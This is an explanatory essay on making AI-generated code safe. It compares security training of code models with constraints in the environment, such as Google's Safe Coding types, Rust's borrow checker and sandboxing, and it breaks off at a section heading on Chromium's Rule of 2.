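# Safe AI-Written Code: Constraining the Environment or Training the Model

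## How AI-written code goes wrong and where it can be stopped

In AI code generation, a language model writes programs from a description in ordinary words. Early tools completed a line while the programmer typed it. Current ones, known as coding agents, take on a whole task, write the files and run them with little human help. Much of the resulting code works, but some of it also contains flaws that let an outsider steal data or take over a machine. Software engineers have two broad remedies. They can change the model so that it writes fewer flaws, or change its surroundings (the programming language, libraries, automatic checks and the isolation in which programs run) so that certain flaws cannot get through or can do little harm, whether a person or a model wrote them.

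### One task, written twice

Suppose a website needs a function that takes a user name and fetches that user's record from a database. Programs give databases their commands in a language called SQL. In Python, the central lines of the function might read:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + name + "'"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The plus signs paste whatever the visitor typed into the middle of the command, which programmers call string concatenation. A second version does the same job:

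```
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = ?", (name,))
```

Here the question mark is a placeholder, and the name is passed separately as a bound parameter. Both versions return the same row when a visitor types `alice`.

An attacker types something else. The standard attack, which MITRE's *CWE-89* sets out step by step, is to enter `name' OR 'a'='a`. (MITRE is an American non-profit research organisation, and CWE-89 is an entry in its numbered catalogue of software flaws, the Common Weakness Enumeration.) The first version then sends the database this command:

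```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = 'name' OR 'a'='a'
```

The attacker's first quotation mark closes the text early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition holds for every row, and the function returns the whole table. The second version looks for a user named `name' OR 'a'='a` and finds no match.

The attacker can sometimes do worse than read the table. If the database server accepts several statements at once, the attacker can add a command that deletes the records. Some servers can also run operating-system commands from inside a query. According to MITRE, a single attack string of this kind worked against many different programs in 2008 and compromised a large number of web servers.

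### Four bug classes

This flaw is SQL injection, one of many bug classes, or families of flaws that share a root cause. The CWE catalogue names and numbers these classes. Version 5.0, which MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announced on 28 October 2026, lists 956 weaknesses. A weakness can lead to a vulnerability if someone malicious discovers and exploits it, as Ji, Jun and colleagues pointed out in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (2024). The concatenated query is little more than a weakness in a script that only its author ever runs, but attackers can exploit it if it sits behind a public login page.

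SQL injection, missing authorisation, use-after-free and buffer overflows are different kinds of failure, and all four rank high in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). SQL injection is second, missing authorisation fourth (up from ninth a year earlier) and use-after-free seventh. Buffer overflows appear in several entries, the highest of which is the broader category of out-of-bounds writes, in fifth place.

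A buffer is a fixed-size block of memory, and C does not stop a program from writing past its end. The example in MITRE's *CWE-121* is a short program that reserves 256 bytes and copies the user's text into them, however long it is. Any excess overwrites neighbouring memory. On the stack, where a program keeps the working data of its current functions, that memory includes the return address, which is the location where the program continues when the function ends. An attacker who overwrites this address can make the program run the attacker's own code with all of the program's privileges.

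A use-after-free also corrupts memory. The program frees a block of memory, giving it back to the system, but keeps the old address and uses it later. In one example from MITRE's *CWE-416*, an error handler frees a block and a logging function further down still reads from it. By then another part of the program may be using the same block. Reading it can leak that part's data, and writing to it can crash the program. If the block now holds the address of a function, an attacker may be able to replace that address and run code of their choice. This flaw and the buffer overflow both break memory safety, the guarantee that a program never reads or writes memory it should not.

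*Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025), a technical report from Google's security engineers, traces injection and memory flaws to one pattern. Each involves a risky operation, which is safe only under a condition the programmer must ensure. For example, the position must lie inside the array, the address must still refer to live memory, or the query must contain no outsider's text. Competent programmers keep making these mistakes because whether the condition holds often depends on code in a distant part of the program.

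A missing authorisation check fits that pattern less well. The first example in MITRE's *CWE-862* is a function that looks up an employee by name. Its query uses a bound parameter, with a code comment explaining that this avoids SQL injection. But the function never checks whether the person asking is allowed to see the record, so an attacker may be able to read staff records. The second version of the user lookup could have the same flaw. The flaw isn't visible in the SQL, because the correct rule depends on what the application is for. In another of MITRE's examples, a medical record might be meant only for the patient and the patient's doctor. MITRE rates automated static analysis (software that looks for flaws in code without running it) as highly effective against stack overflows and use-after-free, but of limited use against missing authorisation.

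### Why a model writes flawed code

A language model learns to program by imitating existing code, most of it from public repositories. Ji and colleagues noted that these repositories contain code with known vulnerabilities and largely do not enforce secure practices. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) tested whether insecure training code leads a model to write insecure code. They ran a static analyser over 113,811 Python functions from a public dataset, and it flagged 6,965 of them, about 6%. They then trained a small code model twice, once on all the functions and once on only the unflagged ones. One of their five test tasks was the user lookup. The model trained on all the functions pasted the user name into the query, while the one trained on the unflagged functions used placeholders.

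The result is neat, but the evidence for it is thin. The "secure" query repeatedly included the same condition, both answers needed repair before they could run, and neither model produced anything usable on most of the other tasks. Xia and Alalfi call their evidence weak but supporting. *Broken by Default* (2026) reaches a similar diagnosis by a different method. The models it tested, including GPT-4o, consistently failed when they had to calculate how much memory to request in C, and most C code online omits the overflow check from that calculation. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a correlation.

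After a model learns by imitation, developers train it further by rewarding good outputs, and for code the convenient test of a good output is whether it works. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers often trained code models to do well on functional benchmarks such as HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, but seldom trained them with security as a benchmark. Both versions of the lookup pass a functional test that looks up `alice`, so a reward based on that test does not favor the safe one. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) notes that passing ordinary tests does not establish that a program is secure, for instance against hostile input.

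Users seldom make up for this by asking for security. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional engineers and then watched them work on security-relevant tasks with Google's Gemini coding assistant. None included a security requirement in their first prompt, not even those who had just described the relevant danger in the interview. The sample is small, but security is also usually missing from the files in which developers leave standing instructions for coding agents. Li and Kashiwa (2025), in *Agent READMEs*, examined 2,303 such files and found test procedures in 75.9% of them and security in 14.8%.

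It is less clear how much asking for secure code would help. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026), a prompt that named the weaknesses under test raised the share of outputs that both worked and showed no tested vulnerability from 56.1% to 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Broken by Default* found that an explicit security prompt brought an average improvement of only 4 percentage points, with no measurable effect on memory allocation. The two studies used different models and measures, so the difference between their results may not mean much. I also think the larger gain is close to a best case for prompting, since developers rarely know in advance which weaknesses an attacker will try.

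### From training to execution

Remedies can apply to the generator or to its environment. The generator is the AI model, or the agent built on it, that writes the code. The environment is everything around the generator that determines which code is accepted and what that code can do when it runs, including the language, compiler, libraries, checks and sandbox.

During training, the model's developer can make the concatenated version of the user lookup less likely. Xia and Alalfi did so by removing flawed examples. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes using a second model to score each output for vulnerabilities, with the generator learning partly from that score. Security training refers to changes like these to the model itself.

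When a model generates code, its prompt can include security rules or even the relevant CWE records. In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, adding those records to the prompts of four open-weight models (models that anyone can download) improved security on average, but fewer programs worked. The model may still ignore a rule in its prompt. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) compares the security rules that developers write for coding agents with the built-in controls of one agent, Claude Code, such as permissions and sandbox settings. Telling the agent not to open the password file makes it less likely to do so, while a permission setting can block the attempt. Prompts therefore belong with training, even though they don't change the model's weights.

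The environment can first reject the flawed lookup outright at compilation. A compiler translates code into a form a machine can run and rejects code that breaks the language's rules. Those rules can include a ban on outside text in queries. Python checks little before a program runs, so a Python project would need a separate automatic check to enforce the ban.

The next stage is review by colleagues, tests and static analysers. Review can in principle catch any class of flaw, including the missing authorisation check, but it isn't guaranteed to. Bappy and colleagues found that engineers who use AI assistants shift their security thinking from writing code to reviewing it, where it competes with time pressure and becomes less consistent.

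Once the code runs, the environment can still limit the damage. A sandbox isolates running code by limiting its access to files, the network and other programs. Similarly, MITRE recommends giving a database account only the privileges its task requires. If the lookup's account can only read the users table, an injected command to delete the records fails, but the injected `OR` still returns every row.

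Coding agents don't always follow this order. An agent often runs its code while still writing it, to check whether it works, so the code can execute before any human reviews it.

### Lowering the odds or removing the possibility

The two remedies aim at different things. Security training lowers the probability that a given piece of code contains a flaw. A language rule or a restricted library removes the possibility of one bug class wherever the rule applies, and leaves the other classes as they were. (A sandbox does neither: it accepts that flaws will occur and limits what they cost.)

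The difference matters in a large program. Suppose a program queries its database in 500 places, and the generator gets each query wrong with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The expected number of injection flaws is five, and the chance of having none is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. If security training cuts the error rate tenfold, the expected number falls to 0.5, but the chance of at least one flaw is still 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, about 39%, and one flaw may be enough for an attacker. Kern therefore calls a program safe, with respect to some kind of bad behaviour, only if no possible execution shows that behaviour, even when an attacker supplies the inputs. Testing cannot establish this for a sizeable program, because tests only sample the possible executions.

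Advocates of training can fairly answer that rules catch only the flaws that someone has managed to state as a rule. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found that when users create programs by describing what they want to an agent, the agent tends to put finishing the immediate task before checking its security, and may miss requirements that the user did not spell out. A typical example is a check on the server that a visitor is allowed to see a given record. A model trained to meet such requirements would help in any programming language, and nobody would have to rewrite old code first. But the study also recommends turning recurring requirements of this kind into rules that the software around the agent can check, so rules may come to cover some of what now needs judgement. The choice between the remedies depends mostly on how much more rules can cover and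 how low training can push the error rate on the rest.

In this dispute, "safe" code means code free of exploitable flaws. Whether the model that wrote it is malicious is a separate question. The methods in *Safe Coding*, which Google's security engineers developed over more than a decade, help well-intentioned developers avoid mistakes. Kern notes that these methods are not intended to give assurance where developers may be malicious.

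## The case for languages and libraries that rule out bugs

Kern argues that injection and memory flaws come from risky operations that are safe only under conditions that depend on distant code. If so, training programmers to be more careful doesn't remove the cause. Kern would instead remove those operations from most of the program, so that the compiler or an automatic check rejects any attempt to use them. This set of practices is called Safe Coding.

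### Conditions that depend on distant code

A risky operation has what Kern calls a safety precondition, a condition that must hold immediately before the operation runs, or it may misbehave. Preconditions spread from a function to its callers. Suppose a shop's software has a function called `getWidgetsBy(criterion)`, which pastes its argument into an SQL query and runs it. The function is harmless as long as its callers pass only fixed text. Whoever writes a call to it has to know that, so the function is itself a risky operation, and so is any function that passes its own argument to it. Someone reviewing a single query has to know what every direct and indirect caller might pass. Google, in its handbook *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*, doubts that reviewers can keep this up over the long run.

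A compiler can remove a safety check even when the programmer has written the right one. One of Kern's examples is a short C function that adds a base and an offset to get a position in an array of 42 elements. It rejects negative inputs, then a negative sum, then a sum of 42 or more. If the base is the largest integer the type can hold and the offset is 2, the addition overflows. The C standard classes this as undefined behaviour, so it places no limits on what the program may do. A compiler may therefore assume that overflow never happens. Without overflow, two non-negative numbers cannot have a negative sum, so version 14.2 of the widely used compiler GCC deletes the check for a negative sum as redundant when optimising. The program then tries to read an address more than eight billion bytes before the start of the array.

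### Vec: a runtime check and an invariant

Programs need some risky operations, such as reading memory and querying a database. Kern proposes confining these operations to safe abstractions, which are modules whose callers have no safety preconditions to meet. The code inside the module ensures that each risky operation it performs is safe, whatever arguments callers pass.

Rust's standard list type, `Vec`, works this way. A simplified version, adapted from Kern's, looks like this:

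```
pub struct Vec<T> {
    start: *const T,   // address of the first element (private)
    count: usize,      // number of elements (private)
}

impl<T> Vec<T> {
    pub fn get_item(&self, i: usize) -> &T {
        if i >= self.count {
            panic!("no such element");
        }
        unsafe { &*self.start.add(i) }
    }
}
```

The field `start` is a raw pointer, a bare memory address like those used in C. Following a raw pointer is risky, so Rust permits it only in code marked `unsafe`. For the access to be safe here, the position must lie inside the list, which the `if` line checks on every call. (The type `usize` has no negative values, so the line need not check for them.) The pointer must also lead to a live block of memory that holds `count` valid elements. The method does not check this, and it could not do so from a raw address alone.

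The method relies instead on a type invariant, a property that every value of a type has for as long as it exists. Anyone can confirm this invariant by reading one module. The constructor, which creates a new list, must reserve a large enough block and fill it. The other methods must preserve the property, for instance by never freeing the block while the list is in use. Since `start` and `count` are private, the compiler rejects outside code that tries to change them. Nobody has to read the rest of the program, even if it runs to millions of lines, to know that the pointer is valid.

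The bounds check adds one comparison per access. Kern describes the overhead as often negligible, partly because compilers remove checks they can prove unnecessary, as in a loop over exactly the elements of the list. If the check fails, the program panics, which by default stops it in a controlled way. The `get` method instead returns an explicit "nothing there" value. Either way, the program still has a bug, because it asked for an element that does not exist, and an attacker may be able to use a panic to crash a server. But the attacker can no longer use the bug to read neighbouring memory.

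### TrustedSqlString: a query that does not compile

No runtime check of this sort can protect a database query, because the query's safety depends on where its text came from. By the time the query reaches the database library, it is only a sequence of characters, and `'a'='a'` looks the same whether the developer or an attacker typed it. The requirement that a query be "safely constructed" is also too vague to enforce, so Kern instead requires every piece of the query to be text that the developers wrote themselves, such as a string that appears literally in the source code. This condition is stricter but easier to verify.

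Google made this condition the invariant of a type called `TrustedSqlString`. In the programming language Go, the central trick takes only a few lines. The handbook's version depends on a string type that is private to the library:

```
type stringLiteral string

func (q *Query) AppendLiteral(part stringLiteral) { ... }
```

Code outside the library cannot name the private type, so it has no way to convert an ordinary string into it. Go does, however, convert text in quotation marks automatically. Applied to the user lookup, the rule has this effect:

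```
q.AppendLiteral("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = ?")               // compiles
q.AppendLiteral("SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + name + "'")  // does not compile
```

The value of `name` is unknown until the program runs, so the expression on the second line is an ordinary string, and the compiler rejects it. The safe database interface accepts only queries built through this library and takes the visitor's input separately, so code that searches by name compiles only if it uses a bound parameter.

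The type is useless if programmers can bypass it by calling the ordinary query function, which accepts any string, so Google also needs an automatic check that blocks direct calls to that function. Kern recommends that the error message name the safe alternative, so that programmers get the guidance when they need it. Java lacks Go's way of requiring a constant argument, so a compiler plug-in checks for one instead.

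Some programs, such as data analytics tools that run their users' own queries, need arbitrary SQL. For these cases Google has a separate package, `unsafequery`, and a security engineer must approve each new use. According to the handbook, only a small fraction of Google's queries use this package, and one engineer at a time, working part-time on a rota, handles these and similar approvals for hundreds to thousands of developers. In a submission to the American standards agency NIST, Google compared such exempted code to Rust's `unsafe` blocks.

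A more complex version of the design protects against cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker gets a website to show other visitors a page containing the attacker's script. HTML, the language of web pages, has no equivalent of a bound parameter, and how a piece of text should be treated depends on where it goes. Within a paragraph, neutralising the characters that mark the start of a script is enough. In a link, a web address that begins with `javascript:` can run code without any of those characters. Google therefore has one type for page content (`SafeHtml`), another for links (`SafeUrl`) and so on. Its template system works out the context of each gap in a page, then either cleans the text for that context or requires a value of the right type. Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, describe related restrictions against XSS that arises in the browser's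 own page-handling code. They argue that decades of experience have shown that inspection and testing alone are not enough in complex applications.

### Ownership, borrowing and lifetimes

`Vec` can keep its memory allocated because it holds the only pointer to that memory. But many parts of a program often share data, and in C any of them can free it while the others still hold its address. Memory-safe languages prevent this in different ways.

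In Go, Java and Python, application code does not normally free memory. A garbage collector, part of the software that runs the program, frees only blocks that no live reference can reach, so use-after-free cannot occur. Garbage collection adds work while the program runs, which can be unacceptable in an operating-system kernel or a small device.

Reference counting attaches a counter to each block. Copying a reference adds one to the counter, destroying a reference subtracts one, and the program frees the block when the count reaches zero. This avoids a separate search for unreachable blocks, but every copy requires updating a counter. If two blocks refer to each other, their counts never reach zero and they stay in memory for good, which is wasteful but doesn't break memory safety.

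Rust offers reference counting as a library type, but by default its compiler settles the matter before the program runs. Each value has one owner, usually a variable, and Rust frees the value when its owner goes out of scope, meaning that execution leaves the block of code in which the programmer declared the variable. Other code can borrow the value through a reference. Every reference has a lifetime, which the Rust Project's *Lifetimes* defines as a region of code in which the reference must be valid. This short program contains a use-after-free:

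```
let r;
{
    let s = String::from("alice");
    r = &s;              // r borrows s
}                        // s goes out of scope; Rust frees its memory
println!("{r}");         // r still refers to that memory
```

The last line uses `r`, so the borrow must remain valid until then, but `s` ends at the closing brace. The compiler compares the two regions, finds that the reference outlasts `s`, and rejects the program with the error that `s` "does not live long enough". (Brown University's *Validating References with Lifetimes* has a very similar example, with a number instead of a string.) An equivalent C program would normally compile, and might print whatever now occupies that memory.

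The check also works across functions. In an example from the Rust Project's manual on unsafe code, a function takes a reference to a number and returns a reference to text. The function's signature requires the text to remain valid for as long as the number does. The body creates a new string and returns a reference to it, but the string is destroyed when the function ends, so the compiler rejects the function. The compiler can check the function's body and its callers separately because it checks each against the signature.

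Rust also prevents code from changing a value while another part of the program holds an ordinary reference to it. This stops a subtler kind of use-after-free. When a list grows, it may have to move to a larger block of memory, and any existing reference to one of its elements would then point to the old, freed block. The compiler rejects an append while such a reference is still in use.

For many programs, a garbage-collected language is enough. The Python user lookup had no risk of a buffer overflow or use-after-free in its own code and needed protection only from injection. Ownership matters most for software that people would otherwise write in C or C++.

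### From safe parts to a safe program

Kern calls code safe if it contains no risky operations. The larger claim of Safe Coding is that if a whole program consists only of safe code and correctly built safe abstractions, no possible execution shows the kinds of bad behaviour in question.

The argument is that the precondition of every risky operation in the program holds. Each risky operation sits inside an abstraction, and whoever verified that abstraction established that the precondition holds, provided that callers are safe code and obey the language's type rules. The compiler and automatic checks confirm that they do. Safe callers also cannot break the abstraction's invariants, because its fields are private. Code inside other abstractions could break them, since it may use risky operations, so its reviewers must make sure that it does not.

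Kern takes this reasoning from formal verification, the practice of proving properties of programs mathematically. Its basic statement, the Hoare triple, has the form {P} C {Q}: if P is true before the code C runs, then Q is true afterwards. Suppose a function takes inputs x and y, runs the statements s₁ to sₙ, and then performs a risky operation whose safety precondition is R(x, y). If the function requires P(x) and Q(x, y) of its callers, the verifier must prove

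{P(x) ∧ Q(x, y)} s₁; …; sₙ {R(x, y)}

This proof covers only one function, so each caller has to establish P and Q, often by imposing conditions on its own callers. This is the same problem that `getWidgetsBy` had. Safe Coding moves P into a type and tests Q inside the function. In `get_item`, x is the list and y is the position. P is the invariant that `start` points to a live block of `count` valid elements, Q is the requirement that the position be less than `count`, and R is that a valid element exists at that position. Any `Vec` already satisfies P, and the method tests Q, so the caller only has to pass arguments of the right types, which the compiler checks.

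In the earlier example, a generator got 1% of a program's 500 database queries wrong, which made at least one injection flaw almost certain without protection. With `TrustedSqlString`, the same error rate determines how often the compiler rejects a first attempt. The chance of an injection flaw in the finished program depends on the library, how well the rule is enforced and any approved exemptions, so it would be no higher with 5,000 ordinary queries.

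The Scattered Thoughts blog post *How safe is zig* describes unsafe code as adding new axioms, and the compiler as checking that programmers combine them in valid ways. RustBelt, by Jung and colleagues, makes this idea mathematically precise for Rust. According to *Refactoring and Equivalence in Rust* (2026), it was the first machine-checked proof that the type system of a realistic subset of Rust is sound.

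The usual way to prove that well-typed programs have no undefined behaviour is to show that such a program can always take its next step and remains well-typed when it does. *Modular Formal Verification of Rust Programs with Unsafe Blocks* (2022) explains that this fails for Rust because unsafe code does not obey the type rules of safe Rust. RustBelt instead defines the meaning of each type as a logical condition. A library that uses unsafe code internally must satisfy the condition for its public interface. If every such library does, well-typed safe code that uses them cannot have undefined behaviour.

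### Gaps in the argument

The argument works only if someone verifies each library, and in practice people often do this by careful reading. The reasoning for `TrustedSqlString` is short. An empty query contains no outsider's text, and appending a string from the source code adds none, so no query built this way contains any. A data structure full of raw pointers takes far more reasoning, and a reviewer can easily look in the wrong place. If someone adds a method to `Vec` that sets `count` to a larger number, the method needs no `unsafe` marker, but after it runs, the bounds check allows positions past the end of the block. Kern therefore wants reviewers to read the whole module, not just the marked lines.

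Kern thinks informal verification is good enough in most cases, for two reasons. Designers make these abstractions self-contained, so an expert can reason about each in isolation. And the most common defects have historically come from application code that used a risky operation directly, not from subtle mistakes inside well-vetted libraries. The second reason is more persuasive, because it means Safe Coding can prevent many defects even if some libraries contain errors. Those errors would still matter, since each would affect every program that uses the library, though one repair to the library would fix them all.

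A full mathematical proof would close this gap, but Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, judges such proofs economically infeasible for the vast majority of software modules. The paper's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines of C with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Enyedi would instead have people certify reusable modules to different levels of assurance, and require both programmers and AI agents to build from them.

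That judgement about cost may not last. Speaking at the Black Hat security conference about Microsoft's experience, Weston said that AI agents had brought a "massive production increase" in formal verification and had exposed a potentially catastrophic flaw that every test and human expert had missed (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This is one speaker's account in an interview, without figures, and the outlet's video partner discloses a paid media partnership. But if agents do make proofs cheap, that would most strengthen the weakest part of Kern's argument.

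The language also affects how far programmers can trust an invariant. In TypeScript, a variable's actual value may not match its declared type, because the designers deliberately let programmers leave parts of a program untyped. C allows conversions that bypass the type system altogether. Java's type system is stronger, but Java has reflection, which lets a running program inspect and alter its own parts, including the private fields on which an invariant depends. Go does not let reflection modify such fields in another package, and Rust has no built-in reflection. In dynamic languages, privacy is often little more than a naming convention, so a Python version of `TrustedSqlString` would depend heavily on separate checks and on programmers following the convention.

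An invariant can also fall short of the property people want. `TrustedSqlString` relies on text from the source code, which is usually but not always trustworthy, and a determined programmer can defeat it without breaking its type rules. The guarantee also covers only the bug classes for which someone has written a rule. Google's handbook calls broken access control, which includes missing authorisation, a tricky problem.

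### What Google reports

Google's large-scale use of these methods provides the main practical evidence for them. *Secure by Design*, which describes Google's web framework, reports that hundreds of complex web applications built on it together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. According to Kern, nobody has ever reported an XSS flaw in Google Photos, whose developers used the secure frameworks from the start. Kern also states that the hundreds of Google applications that use the safe database interfaces have had no reported SQL injection for more than a decade. Outside web software, Kern's main example is Android, where memory-safety flaws fell after Google began to favour memory-safe languages for new code.

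These are Google's own figures, and they count only the flaws that were reported. Outsiders had a reason to look for XSS flaws, at least, because Google pays rewards for reporting them. *Secure by Design* notes that the number of reports fell while the rewards and the number of applications grew. However, there is no controlled comparison, and the applications on the new framework may differ from the rest in other ways.

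It is also hard to say how much of the XSS result comes from types. The framework also has several defences that act in the browser while the page is running, including a policy that restricts which scripts may run. According to Google's own analysis, a classic XSS attack would have to get past the type checks, the template system and this policy. The SQL injection record is better evidence for the type-based method, because Kern attributes it to the redesigned interfaces alone. However, outsiders cannot read the code on Google's servers, so a flaw there could go unreported for longer than one in a web page.

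Programmers accept a ban on risky operations only if they almost never need those operations, so Google first had to build safe libraries that cover nearly everything its applications do. A small team of security experts now maintains both the libraries and the checks, which serve thousands of developers. A company with a handful of programmers could not spread the cost of this work over so many developers, but it can use a memory-safe language and libraries that others have built.

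### Why it should carry over to AI authors

Most of this record concerns code that people wrote. Those who expect it to carry over to AI models point out that a type check depends only on the code. The concatenated query fails to compile whether a new recruit, a security expert or a language model wrote it, regardless of the prompt. Kern's diagnosis also seems to fit models at least as well as people, because a coding agent that sees only part of a large program cannot trace every caller either.

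The growing volume of code is the other half of the case. In written testimony to a US House subcommittee in June 2026, Jack Cable reported a fourteenfold increase in code committed to GitHub over 2025 and said that human review was breaking down under the load. Cable worked on secure software design at the American cybersecurity agency CISA and now heads Corridor, a company that secures AI coding. Corridor gives coding agents security instructions while they plan their work, which Cable reports reduces vulnerabilities among its customers by 60%. If both figures held for the same body of code, it would still end up with 5.6 times as many vulnerabilities as before (14 × 0.4). A compiler's checks can cover fourteen times as much code with more computing time and no additional reviewers.

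Cable therefore called in testimony for preventing whole classes of vulnerabilities at the source, and recommended memory-safe languages. Patching is not keeping up, according to Cable's figures. Anthropic had used its Mythos model to find and disclose more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in other people's software, and by 22 May 2026 developers had fixed only 6% of them. Cable conceded that it was unclear whether new models would keep finding more. Mozilla released fixes for 271 flaws in Firefox that it credited Mythos with finding, while the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, reported just one. If most projects resemble curl, patching old code may be enough.

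The bugs are mostly of familiar kinds, such as buffer overflows. In a talk a few weeks later, *The AI bugpocalypse is here. Now what?*, Cable (2026) concluded from this that a defence against an entire class of bugs also covers those that nobody has found yet. A patch removes one flaw, and a stronger attacking model may find the next. Within its limits, a language's guarantee does not weaken as attackers' models improve. The page on the talk notes that Rust's limits include unsafe code, whose correctness remains the programmer's job.

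Language specialists emphasise feedback instead. Daniel Szoke, who maintains a Rust software development kit at Sentry, argues in *Why Rust is the Ideal Language for Vibe-Coding* (2026) that getting code to run on the first attempt is a weak goal for coding agents. Rust's compiler imposes constraints that an agent cannot ignore and gives it specific information for its next revision. Balahan and Seroter (2026) make a similar case for Go in *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering*. If an agent calls a function that does not exist or passes a value of the wrong type, the compiler reports the mistake within moments, whereas in Python the same mistake may surface only when the program is in use.

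Balahan manages Go as a product at Google and Seroter promotes Google's cloud services, so their enthusiasm is to be expected. More importantly, the errors they describe are mainly ordinary bugs rather than security vulnerabilities. Go's standard query function accepts any string, so the vulnerable user lookup compiles in plain Go. Static types help prevent injection only once someone has built a type such as `TrustedSqlString` and stopped code from bypassing it.

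Approving exceptions is the part of the system that does not scale automatically. Google needs only one part-time engineer for this because developers rarely ask for an exemption. If agents asked as often per line of code as people do, fourteen times as much code would bring fourteen times as many requests, and agents might well ask more often. Google's published figures do not yet show whether they do, since neither Kern nor *Secure by Design* reports separate figures for AI-written code. Future figures should be more informative because AI now generates 75% of Google's new code, according to a statement by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cited in Cable's testimony.

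According to Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026), the company rewrites code in memory-safe languages when it finds a pattern of memory flaws. It supplements this by sandboxing components it knows to be high-risk and by training its Gemini models on key internal libraries, so that its coding agents learn more secure patterns.

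## The case for running AI-written code in a sandbox

A sandbox limits what an attacker can reach by exploiting a bug but leaves the bug in place, whereas a type system rejects programs that contain certain kinds of bugs. Nobody has to foresee the bug or write a rule against it, so the code inside the sandbox can be old C or something a model just wrote that no human has read.

Sandboxes can also cover code that type systems cannot check. A browser's JavaScript engine generates machine code while a page is running, and it omits bounds checks that its analysis finds unnecessary. If the analysis is wrong, the generated code can read or write past the end of an array. Sharma, Balaji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mohabi* that rewriting the engine in Rust would not solve this, because the faulty code does not exist until the engine runs. They built a version of Firefox that confines the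 whole engine. By their own analysis, it would have confined the effects of some engine bugs that Anthropic's Mythos model reported several months later.

### An image parser with an overflow

Suppose a messaging app displays pictures from strangers, and a coding agent has written the parser that turns an image file into pixels. The parser is in C and takes the width and height from the file:

```
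uint32_t size = width * height * 4;   // four bytes per pixel
uint8_t *pixels = malloc(size);       // reserve that much memory
```

The type `uint32_t` holds numbers up to 4,294,967,295, and anything larger wraps round, starting again from zero. An image with a stated width of 32,768 and height of 32,769 needs 4,295,098,368 bytes, so `size` becomes 131,072, enough for only one row. The parser then writes the other rows over the memory beyond the block. The models in *Broken by Default* kept getting this kind of calculation wrong.

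In the worst case, the attacker can turn this overflow into full control of the process in which the parser runs. If that is the app's main process, the attacker can read the user's messages, send new ones in the user's name, and upload the user's files. *Retrofitting Fine Grain Isolation in the Firefox Renderer* (Narayan, Disselkoen et al., 2020) describes the equivalent in a browser, where a Gmail user who follows a link to a page with a malicious video could lose control of the whole mail account, including password-reset messages for other services.

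Now suppose the app runs the parser in a separate process, gives it the bytes of the image and gets pixels back. The operating system blocks that process from opening files or network connections. The same image still lets the attacker take over the parser, but the attacker can do little beyond returning a wrong picture, crashing the parser or wasting processor time. If the process also decodes other people's pictures, the attacker may be able to read or alter those. A fresh sandbox for every image would prevent this, but Narayan and colleagues found the overhead prohibitive for images and did it only for audio, video and fonts.

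The app must also check the data it gets from the parser. If a hijacked parser reports a thousand rows of pixels but returns only ten, and the app uses the reported number without checking it, the app may read or write outside its own buffers. Narayan and colleagues made many mistakes like this when they separated Firefox's media libraries from the rest of the browser. They then built a tool, RLBox, that gives all data from the sandbox a special C++ type, so the compiler rejects code that uses the data without checking it. Their sandbox therefore depends partly on a type system.

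### What enforces the boundary

A program must make a system call, a request to the kernel (the core of the operating system), to open a file or a connection. The simplest sandbox is an ordinary process for which the kernel blocks some of these calls. On Linux, a kernel feature called seccomp restricts which system calls a process can make, and a tool called bubblewrap starts a process that can access only selected folders. The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt. The kernel and the processor already prevent processes from accessing each other's memory, so the parser cannot read the app's messages directly either.

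Containers, such as Docker's, combine several kernel features. Namespaces give each container its own list of processes and its own network interfaces, and control groups cap its use of memory and processor time. But all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose them all. According to *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), blocking more system calls leaves an attacker less of the kernel to attack but breaks programs that need those calls, and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224 system calls. Google's gVisor partly eases this tradeoff by handling the container's requests in a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program. However, intercepting system calls slows programs down (*Mewz*, 2024).

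A virtual machine runs its own kernel. The processor's virtualisation features and a program called a virtual machine monitor separate it from the host, so an attacker who takes over that kernel still has to get past both. The monitor, which imitates hardware such as the disk and network card, can itself have bugs. QEMU, a common monitor, has more than 1.4 million lines of code, while Firecracker, which Amazon built to run its customers' code on shared servers, has about 50,000. Firecracker omits most of the devices that QEMU imitates and is written in Rust.

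WebAssembly puts the boundary inside a single process. Compilers can translate C and other languages into this low-level instruction format. A WebAssembly module keeps its data in one continuous block called a linear memory, and its pointers are offsets from the start of that block instead of real addresses. The runtime, the software that executes the module, ensures that every access stays within the block. An overflow in the image parser could still corrupt the parser's own data, but the parser cannot access the app's data. In 2020, Firefox began shipping a font library confined this way.

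WebAssembly is a form of software-based fault isolation, in which the compiler or runtime adds the restrictions to the code itself. The compiler could therefore be a point of failure, so Sharma and colleagues check the finished machine code with a separate program. This program caught missing restrictions that they would otherwise have overlooked.

Capability-based permissions limit what code can do inside the sandbox. A program normally has all the rights of the user who starts it. Under this scheme, it can use only the resources for which it has been given a capability, a token that identifies a resource and grants the right to use it. The Linux news site LWN describes one such system, Capsicum, which began as a prototype for the FreeBSD operating system. Once a program enters a Capsicum sandbox, it has only the capabilities that it allowed itself beforehand or that another program passes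 to it. The image parser would receive the right to read one open file, and the kernel would refuse to open a second even if the parser supplied its name. Similarly, WebAssembly modules can call only the outside functions that the host program supplies.

### Chromium's Rule of 2

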